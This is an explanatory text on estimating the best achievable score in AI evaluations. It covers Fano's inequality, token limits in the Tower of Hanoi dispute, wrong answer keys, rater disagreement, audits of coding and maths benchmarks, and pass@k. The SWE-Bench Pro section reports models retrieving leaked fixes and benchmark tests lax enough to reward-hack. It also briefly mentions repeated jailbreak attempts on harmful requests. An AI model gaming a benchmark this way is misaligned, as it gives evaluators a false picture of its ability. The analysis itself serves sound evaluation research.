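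The difficulty is that the formula needs the probability of every answer under every set of information, which evaluators seldom have. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives a limit based only on the number of possible answers and the amount of information about them. Information theorists measure that amount in bits, and one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers. With M equally likely answers and I bits of information, the chance of error is at least

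1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

If a task has 16 equally likely answers (log₂ M = 4) and the agent has 2 bits of information about which one is correct, the chance of error is at least 1 − (2 + 1)/4 = 25%, so no agent can succeed more than 75% of the time.

The true ceiling may be far lower than the 75% given by the simplified formula above. If the 2 bits narrow the field to four equally likely answers, the agent has to guess among them and can achieve at most 25%. Another 2-bit clue might point to a single answer that is right about 71% of the time, with the other 15 equally likely whenever it is wrong. The best achievable rate is then about 71%, which is also the limit that the full inequality sets for any 2-bit clue in this example. No 2-bit clue can give a ceiling below 25%. The amount of information therefore only places the ceiling between 25% and 71%, and the evaluator has to examine the clue's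 content to narrow that range.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, used a generalised form of Fano's inequality to limit what a robot can achieve with a given sensor. One of their motivating questions was whether a self-driving car with only cameras must have a higher collision rate than one with more kinds of sensor. They score the robot's performance from 0 to 1 and start with q, the best average score it could get by ignoring its sensor. They then calculate I, the information that the sensor gives about the robot's situation. For a single decision, the best achievable score p must satisfy

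p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

If the sensor gives no information, I is zero and p can't exceed q. The largest p that satisfies the inequality increases with I. If the same movement nearly always avoids the obstacles, the robot can do well without its sensor, so q is high. For tasks with several decisions, Majumdar and colleagues apply the inequality at each step, working backwards from the last decision.

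The proof also applies to non-physical tasks, because it needs only a set of possible situations with their probabilities, a rule for what the agent observes in each, and a score. In Klondike, for example, the situation could be the order of the face-down cards, and the observation could be the face-up cards. For the 16 answers above, q is 1/16 and I is 2 bits, so the inequality gives the same 71%. The limit holds for any agent, regardless of its design, training or computing power, because processing an observation cannot add information about the situation.

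However, the calculation needs the probabilities. A robotics engineer can model the noise in a depth sensor, but nobody has a comparable model of how the text of a news archive relates to next month's election result. Even with a good model, the calculated limit may be higher than any system can reach. Majumdar and colleagues therefore compared their limits with the scores of actual control programs on three problems, including catching a falling object and steering around obstacles. The best achievable score lies between the program's score and the calculated limit, so the evaluator knows it fairly well if the two are close.

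Computation can limit the best achievable result even when a system has all the information it needs. The product of two very large primes determines both primes, so the information ceiling for finding them is 100%, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

### Whether the budget allows it

An agent can't complete a task if every solution would exceed its budget. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a good example because its shortest solution has a known length. The player has to move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't move until the other n − 1 are all on the spare peg, and those disks then have to move again, onto the largest. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n)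 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Developers limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a language model can produce in one answer. Suppose a model has to write out every move, each move takes 10 tokens and the limit is 64,000 tokens:

| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens needed | Share of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
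| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | 16,384% |

No agent can fit the list of moves within the limit when there are 13 or more disks, so the best achievable success rate is zero. The list does fit with 12 or fewer, so a failure there needs another explanation.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

These numbers became important in June 2025, when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, among others, on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers have to swap places, and in Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross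 a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The models had up to 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked their moves.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which Shojaee and colleagues called a "complete accuracy collapse". Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their token allowance left. Giving the models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

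*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen (2025) wrote largely with the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. Apple had used a boat that holds three people for River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which are known to be mathematically unsolvable with a boat that size. A model therefore scored zero even if it correctly said that there was no solution.

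Lawsen's second point concerned the token limit. The first version of Apple's study included Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 20 disks, far more than the limit allowed. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated 8 tokens per move instead of 10, but this barely changes the result, because 13 disks would still take 65,528 tokens. They also noted that the reasoning before the answer counts toward the same limit.

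To show that the models understood the larger puzzles, Lawsen asked several of them to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy reliably. He also criticised the instructions for Blocks World, which asked for the fewest possible moves although the grader accepted any valid solution. A nearly shortest solution is quick to find, but finding the shortest can take vastly longer, so a model that followed the instructions might have used its tokens on a much harder problem than the one Apple graded.

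Shojaee and colleagues revised the study, removing the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they had good evidence that the token limit didn't cause the collapse. The models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, where the list of moves takes up only a few per cent of the token limit. With 8 disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. Lawsen had acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models cut long answers short to save space. That could explain an incomplete list of correct moves, but not an error at move 40.

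In River Crossing, the collapse mostly began at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. These failures count against the models, unlike the zero scores on the impossible puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether random token choices caused the failures, since a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long list. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most likely token. It then failed at 8 disks, whereas with the usual randomness it solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed only at 9. The difference was larger in Blocks World, where it collapsed at 4 blocks without randomness and at 30 with it. Randomness therefore improved the results. DeepSeek-R1's failures at 8 disks were execution errors under the usual setting, because it sometimes solved the puzzle, but a capability limit at temperature zero.

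On his blog, Goedecke objected that supplying the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help because the method appears so often in training data that the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues answered with Checker Jumping, a puzzle that is probably less familiar to the models, where supplying the method didn't help either. The models therefore seem to have had trouble carrying out the steps in both puzzles, whether or not they could have found the method themselves.

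### What the retests found

Models still failed when asked for shorter answers, which suggests that answer length was not the problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one ended. The model still began to fail at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to fail at only 4 disks. In most trials, the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar test in which models played move by move in a simulated puzzle, and this didn't delay the collapse either.

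Results on River Crossing were very different once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible cases. A boat for two can take at most three pairs across, and a boat for three at most five, but a boat for four can take any number. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This takes 197 crossings but little thought, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. The model also had little difficulty with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for its three-pair puzzle. The failures on the three-pair puzzle were therefore a limit of the models Apple tested, not of reasoning models in general.

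Other researchers gave the models tools. Khan and colleagues found that without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at five pairs with a boat for three, and sometimes called solvable puzzles like this "logically impossible". When it could run Python code, it solved the puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it found the error by simulating the plan and switched to the ferrying method. With the same tool, GPT-4o, an older model without the long reasoning, submitted an invalid solution without noticing. These are individual examples, not success rates. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) tested tools more systematically on all four puzzles, giving models Python and a scratchpad for storing partial answers. With these tools, reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty, though neither kind could solve some of the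 puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to see whether they understand the method. As with the letter-string analogies, the ceiling depends on whether the model has a code interpreter. The lower ceiling, without one, is useful for studying how models carry out long procedures in text, but someone who wants the puzzle solved would let the model write the program.

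A different harness can greatly raise the ceiling, even without a program to generate the moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution of the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a single error. The system, MAKER, asks for each move separately and chooses it by voting among repeated answers. Language models can therefore carry out the steps when the harness separates them, and the failures at 8 disks depended on how the earlier experiments had used the models.

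Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that voting on single steps doesn't work equally well for every puzzle. They gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two other models the solution method and asked for one step at a time. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step, so voting could correct the errors. But in large Checker Jumping puzzles, it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps, and then voting tends to confirm the mistake. When o4-mini also looked several moves ahead at the difficult points, it could solve puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, whereas single steps with voting failed beyond 11. The difficult steps were largely different for each model, which suggests that they depend more on the model than on the puzzle.

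Newer models have done better on some of the same kinds of puzzle without elaborate harnesses. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on block-stacking problems, and cites comparable results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the claim of collapse with the gold medals that reasoning models soon won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medals don't contradict Apple's measurements, because an olympiad problem requires a short, clever argument, while Tower of Hanoi requires a long, dull procedure. But they make it hard to argue that the collapse revealed a general barrier to reasoning.

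### When nobody knows the best possible result

Most of the work that people want from AI systems has no formula like 2ⁿ − 1 that gives the best possible result. Nobody can list all the ways to fix a bug in a large program, or prove how good a market analysis could be. Evaluators usually have only an example of success, such as a reference solution that passes the tests or a record of what human experts achieved. An example shows that a result is possible but doesn't rule out a better one. If experts complete 70 of 100 coding tasks within the time limit, the attainable success rate is at least 70%, and the other 30 tasks may be impossible or just hard.

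Even this lower limit holds only if the expert had the same information and budget as the system. A programmer who wrote the reference solution after discussing the bug with colleagues may have known things that the task description leaves out. The success must also be repeatable. A working program or a valid proof will pass again if it is rechecked, but a correct forecast may have been luck. If two forecasters independently guess the results of 100 coin tosses, about 75 of the tosses will get at least one correct guess, although no forecaster can expect to get more than 50 right.

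A successful run shows only that its own budget was enough. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) measure effort by combining time, tokens, tool calls and files read. They define the effort a task requires as that of the lowest-effort run that succeeds with a chosen reliability. Their opening example is an agent that spends several minutes rereading a website's files before making a two-line change to an icon. They built 121 code edits in a simulator and constructed the lowest-effort successful run for each, which they call an oracle, so they could measure the minimum exactly. In a real project, someone may always find a run that takes less effort than the best one known. An evaluator who sets the budget at the effort of the best known run can be confident that the task is attainable, but can't conclude that a smaller budget would make it impossible.

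Repeated failure doesn't establish an upper limit. An early version of the card game FreeCell came with 32,000 numbered deals, and in 1994 and 1995 volunteers on the internet shared solutions to all of them except number 11982. Their failure was a good reason to suspect that the deal was unwinnable, but it didn't prove it. FreeCell is simple enough that later work could confirm that the deal is unwinnable. For a coding task that nobody has completed, there is usually no such check, so the evaluator can't tell whether the task is impossible or a better programmer could complete it.

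## How wrong answer keys and faulty graders lower the achievable score

Some tasks are impossible only because the evaluators made a mistake. The answer key may be wrong, the question may have two reasonable readings when the key allows only one, or the grading program may reject correct work. These faults lower the achievable success rate just as unwinnable deals do in Klondike solitaire, but evaluators can find and fix them.

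### A perfect solver facing wrong keys

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A solver that answers every question correctly is marked wrong on those 50 and scores 95%. To score higher, a solver would have to match some of the key's wrong answers, either by luck, by making the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, or by having seen the key.

Less accurate solvers lose points too. If a solver answers a share a of the questions correctly and a share e of the keys is wrong, its expected score is

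S = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)em

where m is the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. (The formula assumes that wrong keys are equally common on easy and hard questions.) With four options per question, m is about 1/3. These are the results when 5% of the keys are wrong:

| Questions answered correctly | Score | Share of failures that were correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 57.7% | 7% |
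| 90% | 85.7% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

Wrong answer keys cause few of the weakest solver's failures but most of the failures of a solver that is 98% accurate. A benchmark can therefore be useful for years and then become misleading once systems get good at it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a repaired coding benchmark, cites Nadgir and colleagues for the similar point that flaws often surface only when agents are strong enough to reach them.

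An ambiguous question lowers the achievable score less than a wrong key does. As with the unstated sorting order, a perfect solver still passes half of the questions that have two equally good readings, so 100 such questions lower it as much as 50 wrong keys.

### Ceilings from disagreement between raters

Essays have no answer key, only the scores that human raters gave them, and raters get tired and careless. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculated how closely a perfect scoring program could agree with such scores. Uto treats a rater's score as the essay's true score, meaning the average that all possible raters would give it, plus a random error. The program has to match the average of two raters. If the true scores have variance σ_T² and one rater's errors have variance σ_ε², averaging two raters halves the error variance. The reliability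 of the average is then

ρ = σ_T²/(σ_T² + σ_ε²/2)

and a program that knew every true score would have a correlation of √ρ with it. Uto shows that √ρ is also a good approximation to the ceiling for quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement in this field. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

If the true scores and the errors have equal variance, two raters' scores correlate at 0.5. The reliability of their average is 1/1.5 = 0.67, and the ceiling is √0.67 = 0.82. Uto found nearly the same values in ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, where the raters' agreement averages 0.501 and the ceiling 0.816. In ASAP, a set of English essays on eight topics, the raters agree more (0.754) and the ceiling is 0.926.

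Researchers have often used the agreement between two raters as the ceiling for a program's score, but this sets the ceiling too low. Both raters make errors, whereas the program only has to match their average, in which some of those errors cancel out. On one ASAP topic, the raters agreed at 0.721 and a program called NPCR reached 0.856, which looks superhuman next to the raters' agreement but is below the calculated ceiling of 0.915.

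In simulations where Uto knew the true scores, the estimated ceiling was never more than about 0.01 too high. But the simulated raters made independent errors. If real raters share a bias, averaging their scores doesn't remove it, and their agreement makes the scores look more reliable than they are. The true ceiling may then be lower than the estimate.

Shared bias is a particular problem when an AI model does the grading. A judge biased towards one system's style will favour that system on question after question, so adding questions doesn't average the bias out. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the reliability of such scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, a single judge could reach a reliability of at most 0.600 with any number of questions, or 0.798 counting only the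 six current judges out of nine. Asking the judge to choose between two answers, instead of marking each out of five, raised the limit to 0.986 in a test of 11 systems. However, a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

People can disagree about the emotion in a text without anyone being careless. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) estimated the lowest possible error for a program predicting which emotion a randomly chosen annotator would pick. If 70% of annotators would call a comment angry, for example, the lowest possible error on that comment is 30%. This is the Bayes error again, for which Fano's inequality gives a looser limit.

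GoEmotions, the main dataset, has only about 3.4 annotators per text, and with so few, agreement looks higher than it is. In the 70% example, three annotators are unanimous 37% of the time, which gives an estimated error of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives an estimate of one third. The average estimate is 21%, well below the true 30%.

With the emotions grouped into seven classes, counting the labels gives a lowest possible error of 25.8%, while a method that corrects for the missing annotators gives 39.1%. Inoshita's main classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time, so it could improve by 13 percentage points under the first estimate but not at all under the second. Across all the methods, estimates of the unavoidable share of its errors ranged from 38% to 103%, although a share cannot exceed 100%. After further checks, Inoshita claimed only that at least about 33% of the errors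 were unavoidable.

Some of the disagreement comes from careless labelling, which better annotators could reduce. When Inoshita removed an estimate of this carelessness, the lower figure for the seven classes fell from 25.8% to 19.7%. How much of the disagreement is due to carelessness matters to someone deciding whether to pay for new labels, since new labels can't make an ambiguous text clear.

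### Relabelling a sample by hand

A more direct method is to relabel a sample of items and count the mistakes. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) did this for a dataset of Tamil telephone calls used to test whether a program can tell from eight seconds of audio that a speaker has finished rather than paused. The first labels came from a simple rule. To check them, a person listened once to each of 197 clips without seeing the labels. Santhoshkumar then tried seven AI models on the same clips and used the one that agreed with the listener most often (97.5% of the time) to relabel all 18,485 clips in the dataset.

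The listener's verdicts also give an estimate of how many of the new labels are wrong. On the 62.3% of test clips where the rule and the chosen AI model agreed, the label was right 99.3% of the time. On the other 37.7%, it was right 93.5% of the time. The ceiling is the weighted average:

0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

The best program scored 86.1%, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of its errors. The estimate is rough, because the AI model and the listener disagreed on only about five of the 197 clips, and changing a couple of verdicts would shift it noticeably. The listener also made mistakes. All seven AI models contradicted the same three human labels, and Santhoshkumar listened again and found that the models were right.

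The rule labelled a pause as unfinished whenever it fell inside one segment of the transcript, but the listener agreed with only 44.4% of those labels. Santhoshkumar points out that the rule recorded where a transcriber had put a line break, not whether the speaker had finished.

### Audits of coding and mathematics benchmarks

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. It grades the model's fix with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. The model can't see these tests, and a different solution that works just as well may fail them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

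OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't include. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs together and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

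OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose probably have fewer faults of this kind, since o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept at least one solution. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%.

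In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so both counts treat them as sound. In one broken task, the instructions show a line of text starting with one space but the tests expect two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

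Faults are also common in mathematics benchmarks, even when experts write the questions. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems were erroneous. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which puts the final figure at 42%.

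Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that every model scored higher on the corrected version but the ranking hardly changed. This is to be expected, because a wrong key penalises every model that solves the problem. The gaps between models are less trustworthy than the ranking. If 42% of the keys were wrong, a model that could solve 90% of the problems would score about 52% and one that could solve 60% would score about 35%, so a 30-point difference in ability would appear as about 17 points.

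### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

In eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score more than about 70%. To score 80.3%, a model must pass 587 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, that would have to include at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the AI agents and researcher called broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken.

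Part of the answer lies in how OpenAI defines "broken". The term covers tests that are too strict, instructions that leave out requirements, and instructions that mislead. But it also covers tests that check too little, which let an incomplete solution pass. A fault of that kind makes a task easier, so it shouldn't lower the ceiling. Taking out the tasks where it was the main fault gives:

| | AI agents and researcher | Engineers |
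| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks called broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Main fault is that tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other broken tasks | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Ceiling if the other broken tasks are impossible | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The best score is still 4 or 5 points too high. The most innocent explanation is that many broken tasks are unfair but can still be passed. A model can pass a test that requires a particular function name by guessing the name, and it may choose the right reading of a vague instruction. If the remaining broken tasks accepted half of all correct solutions, the ceiling would be about 88%, and a score of 80.3% would need no further explanation.

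Leaked answers are another possibility, and there is direct evidence for them. The tasks come from public projects whose real fixes are online, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* notes that the software supplied with some tasks contained later versions of the project with the fix included. Cursor, which makes coding tools and its own models, examined successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, below both ceilings in the table. The score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models copied known solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

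A model that looks up a fix might have been able to write it without looking. The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14 once they were unavailable. Opus could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without help. Some of that drop may also come from losing legitimate sources, such as online documentation.

Lax tests are common too, even after repairs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2 and found that 23 had tests that would accept an inadequate solution. This doesn't show how often models exploit such tests. Lax tests alone can't push a score above the ceilings in the table, which already assume that every task with lax tests is passable, but they make it easier to get close. If a model passed only 90% of the tasks outside the "other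 broken" group, it would need to pass around half of that group to reach 80.3%.

The leaks are the best-documented explanation, and they clearly inflated some scores. But the score exceeds the ceiling by only about 26 to 36 tasks, and tasks that are unfair but still possible could account for all of that excess. Nobody can say how much each explanation contributed to the 80.3% without checking the runs behind it.

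When a score exceeds an estimated ceiling, both numbers need an audit. The evaluator may have counted possible tasks as impossible, or the system may have seen the answers or passed tests with bad work. Inoshita built this rule into the emotion study, where a classifier that beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error triggers an alarm instead of counting as superhuman.

OpenAI saw a similar warning sign when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called edit_only, which the task didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their official fixes.

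### Why auditing only the failures inflates the score

Graders can reject correct work and accept incorrect work, but evaluators tend to look for mistakes among the failed tasks, where an unfair result is most annoying. Suppose a system solves 400 of 1,000 tasks, and the grader is wrong 5% of the time on both correct and incorrect solutions. The grader rejects 20 of the 400 correct solutions and accepts 30 of the 600 incorrect ones, so the system scores 410. An audit of the failures finds the 20 rejected solutions and raises the score to 430. Because nobody checks the passes, the 30 incorrect solutions still count, and the "corrected" score is 30 tasks too high, whereas the original was 10 too high.

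Deleting the faulty tasks instead of regrading them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 tasks each have two equally good readings, but the grader accepts only one. A capable model will pass about 50 of them by luck. If the auditors examine only its failures, they will delete the other 50 and leave the lucky passes in the score. The result also depends on which model they audit, because faulty tasks that this model happened to pass may stay in the benchmark and unfairly lower another model's score.

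OpenAI's audit of the tasks that o3 struggled with was a sensible way to find out why scores had stopped rising, but it can't give a corrected score for the benchmark. Repairs that start from public complaints probably have a similar bias, since people are more likely to report a test that rejected good work than one that accepted bad work. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark, refined 102 tasks from such reports and outside audits. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, experts audited every task.

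Where that would take too much work, auditors can check random samples of both the passes and the failures and weight the results by the size of each group, much as Santhoshkumar did with the agreed and disputed labels. In the example above, checking 100 of the 410 passes would turn up about 7 undeserved ones, and checking 100 of the 590 failures would turn up about 3 correct solutions. Across the full groups, that is roughly 30 undeserved passes and 20 unfair failures, which brings the estimate back to about 400. The auditors should not know which sample a solution came from, because they may look harder for an excuse if they know it failed.

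## Estimating the ceiling by repeated sampling

When the tasks and graders are sound, repeated attempts can partly separate execution errors from capability limits. If a system fails a task 31 times and then passes it, the 31 failures were execution errors, provided the pass was genuine. If it fails all 32 times, the task may be beyond it, or 32 attempts may have been too few.

### The formula and its estimator

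Suppose a system passes a task with probability p on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 10%, that is 65% after 10 attempts and 99.5% after 50. Tasks differ in p, and pass@k is the average over all of them:

pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If they make n attempts, count the successes c, and put c/n into the formula in place of p, the estimate is too low on average. Suppose a task has p = 50%, so pass@2 is 75%. Two attempts produce no success a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The formula then gives 0%, 75% or 100%, which averages 62.5%.

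The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for testing code-writing models, avoids this error:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n (unrelated to the ceiling C). *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the fraction of all groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, for example, there are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252 = 78%, whereas putting 2/10 into the formula would give 67%.

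The estimator is right on average because any group of k attempts has a (1 − p)^k chance of failing entirely, and averaging over groups doesn't change that. But it needs at least k attempts at each task, and it becomes noisy as k approaches n. When k equals n, the estimate for each task is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise. For a task with p = 1% and 100 attempts, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the pass@1 estimate and 48 percentage points for the pass@100 estimate. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but pass@k estimates at the largest values of k still depend on a few rare successes.

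The attempts also have to be independent. The formula doesn't apply when an agent reads the error messages from its last attempt before starting the next one. It also doesn't apply to the sampling method that Li and colleagues propose, which deliberately varies the attempts so that fewer repeat the same solution. Their method reached the same pass@k with 25–47% fewer attempts on four reasoning benchmarks, and they had to devise a new estimator to measure it.

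### Where the curve ends

As k grows, (1 − p)^k approaches zero for every task with p above zero and stays at 1 for every task with p = 0. The curve's limit is therefore the share of tasks the system has any chance of passing.

This limit isn't very useful if taken literally, because a language model usually gives every possible next fragment of text some probability, however small. Almost any answer that fits in the output therefore has some chance of appearing. It is more practical to ask whether the curve flattens within a feasible number of attempts.

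On a single task with success rate p, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Averaged over a whole benchmark, it usually falls much more slowly. Suppose the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. On a single task with p = 50%, the chance would be 0.2% after 9 attempts. The benchmark average falls more slowly because the easy tasks are solved early, and the tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. With an even spread, about 1 task in k is that hard.

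This pattern, in which multiplying the attempts by a fixed factor always divides the failures by a fixed factor, is a power law. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of tasks is c·p^(α − 1), where c and α are positive constants. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k times this density. Substituting z = kp turns (1 − p)^k into (1 − z/k)^k, which approaches e^(−z) for large k, and takes a factor of k^(−α) outside the integral. The result is

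1 − pass@k ≈ c·Γ(α)·k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. An even spread has c = 1 and α = 1, which gives 1/k. A smaller α means more very hard tasks and slower progress. With α = 0.15, halving the failures takes about 100 times as many attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this on two sets of data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* In one, Pythia language models attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, attackers tried 159 harmful requests on several well-known models, repeating each until the model complied. In both, the failure rate on each item fell exponentially with repeated attempts, while the average across items followed a power law. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the average can follow a power law only if the distribution of success rates across items follows one near zero.

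The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attackers got it to comply with every request within their budget, so there were no requests that almost always failed to slow the decline.

A power law approaches 100% in the end, but if some tasks have p = 0, the actual curve has to level off below that.

### Thirty-two runs of FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tested whether pass@k levels off on a real benchmark as the number of runs grows. It covers the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath as of October 2025, before an audit found errors in 42% of the benchmark. Earlier work had suggested that each doubling of runs adds about the same number of percentage points to pass@k. If that continued, models would eventually solve every problem given enough runs.

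Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times:

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | pass@k | Gain from doubling (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. On that trend, going from 32 runs to 64 would add about half a point and later doublings would add nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. If each gain were instead 70% of the last, which also fits the later rows fairly well, all further doublings together would add 3.5 points and the limit would still be just under 50%. Epoch AI acknowledged that a very slowly rising curve with no limit could also fit the data.

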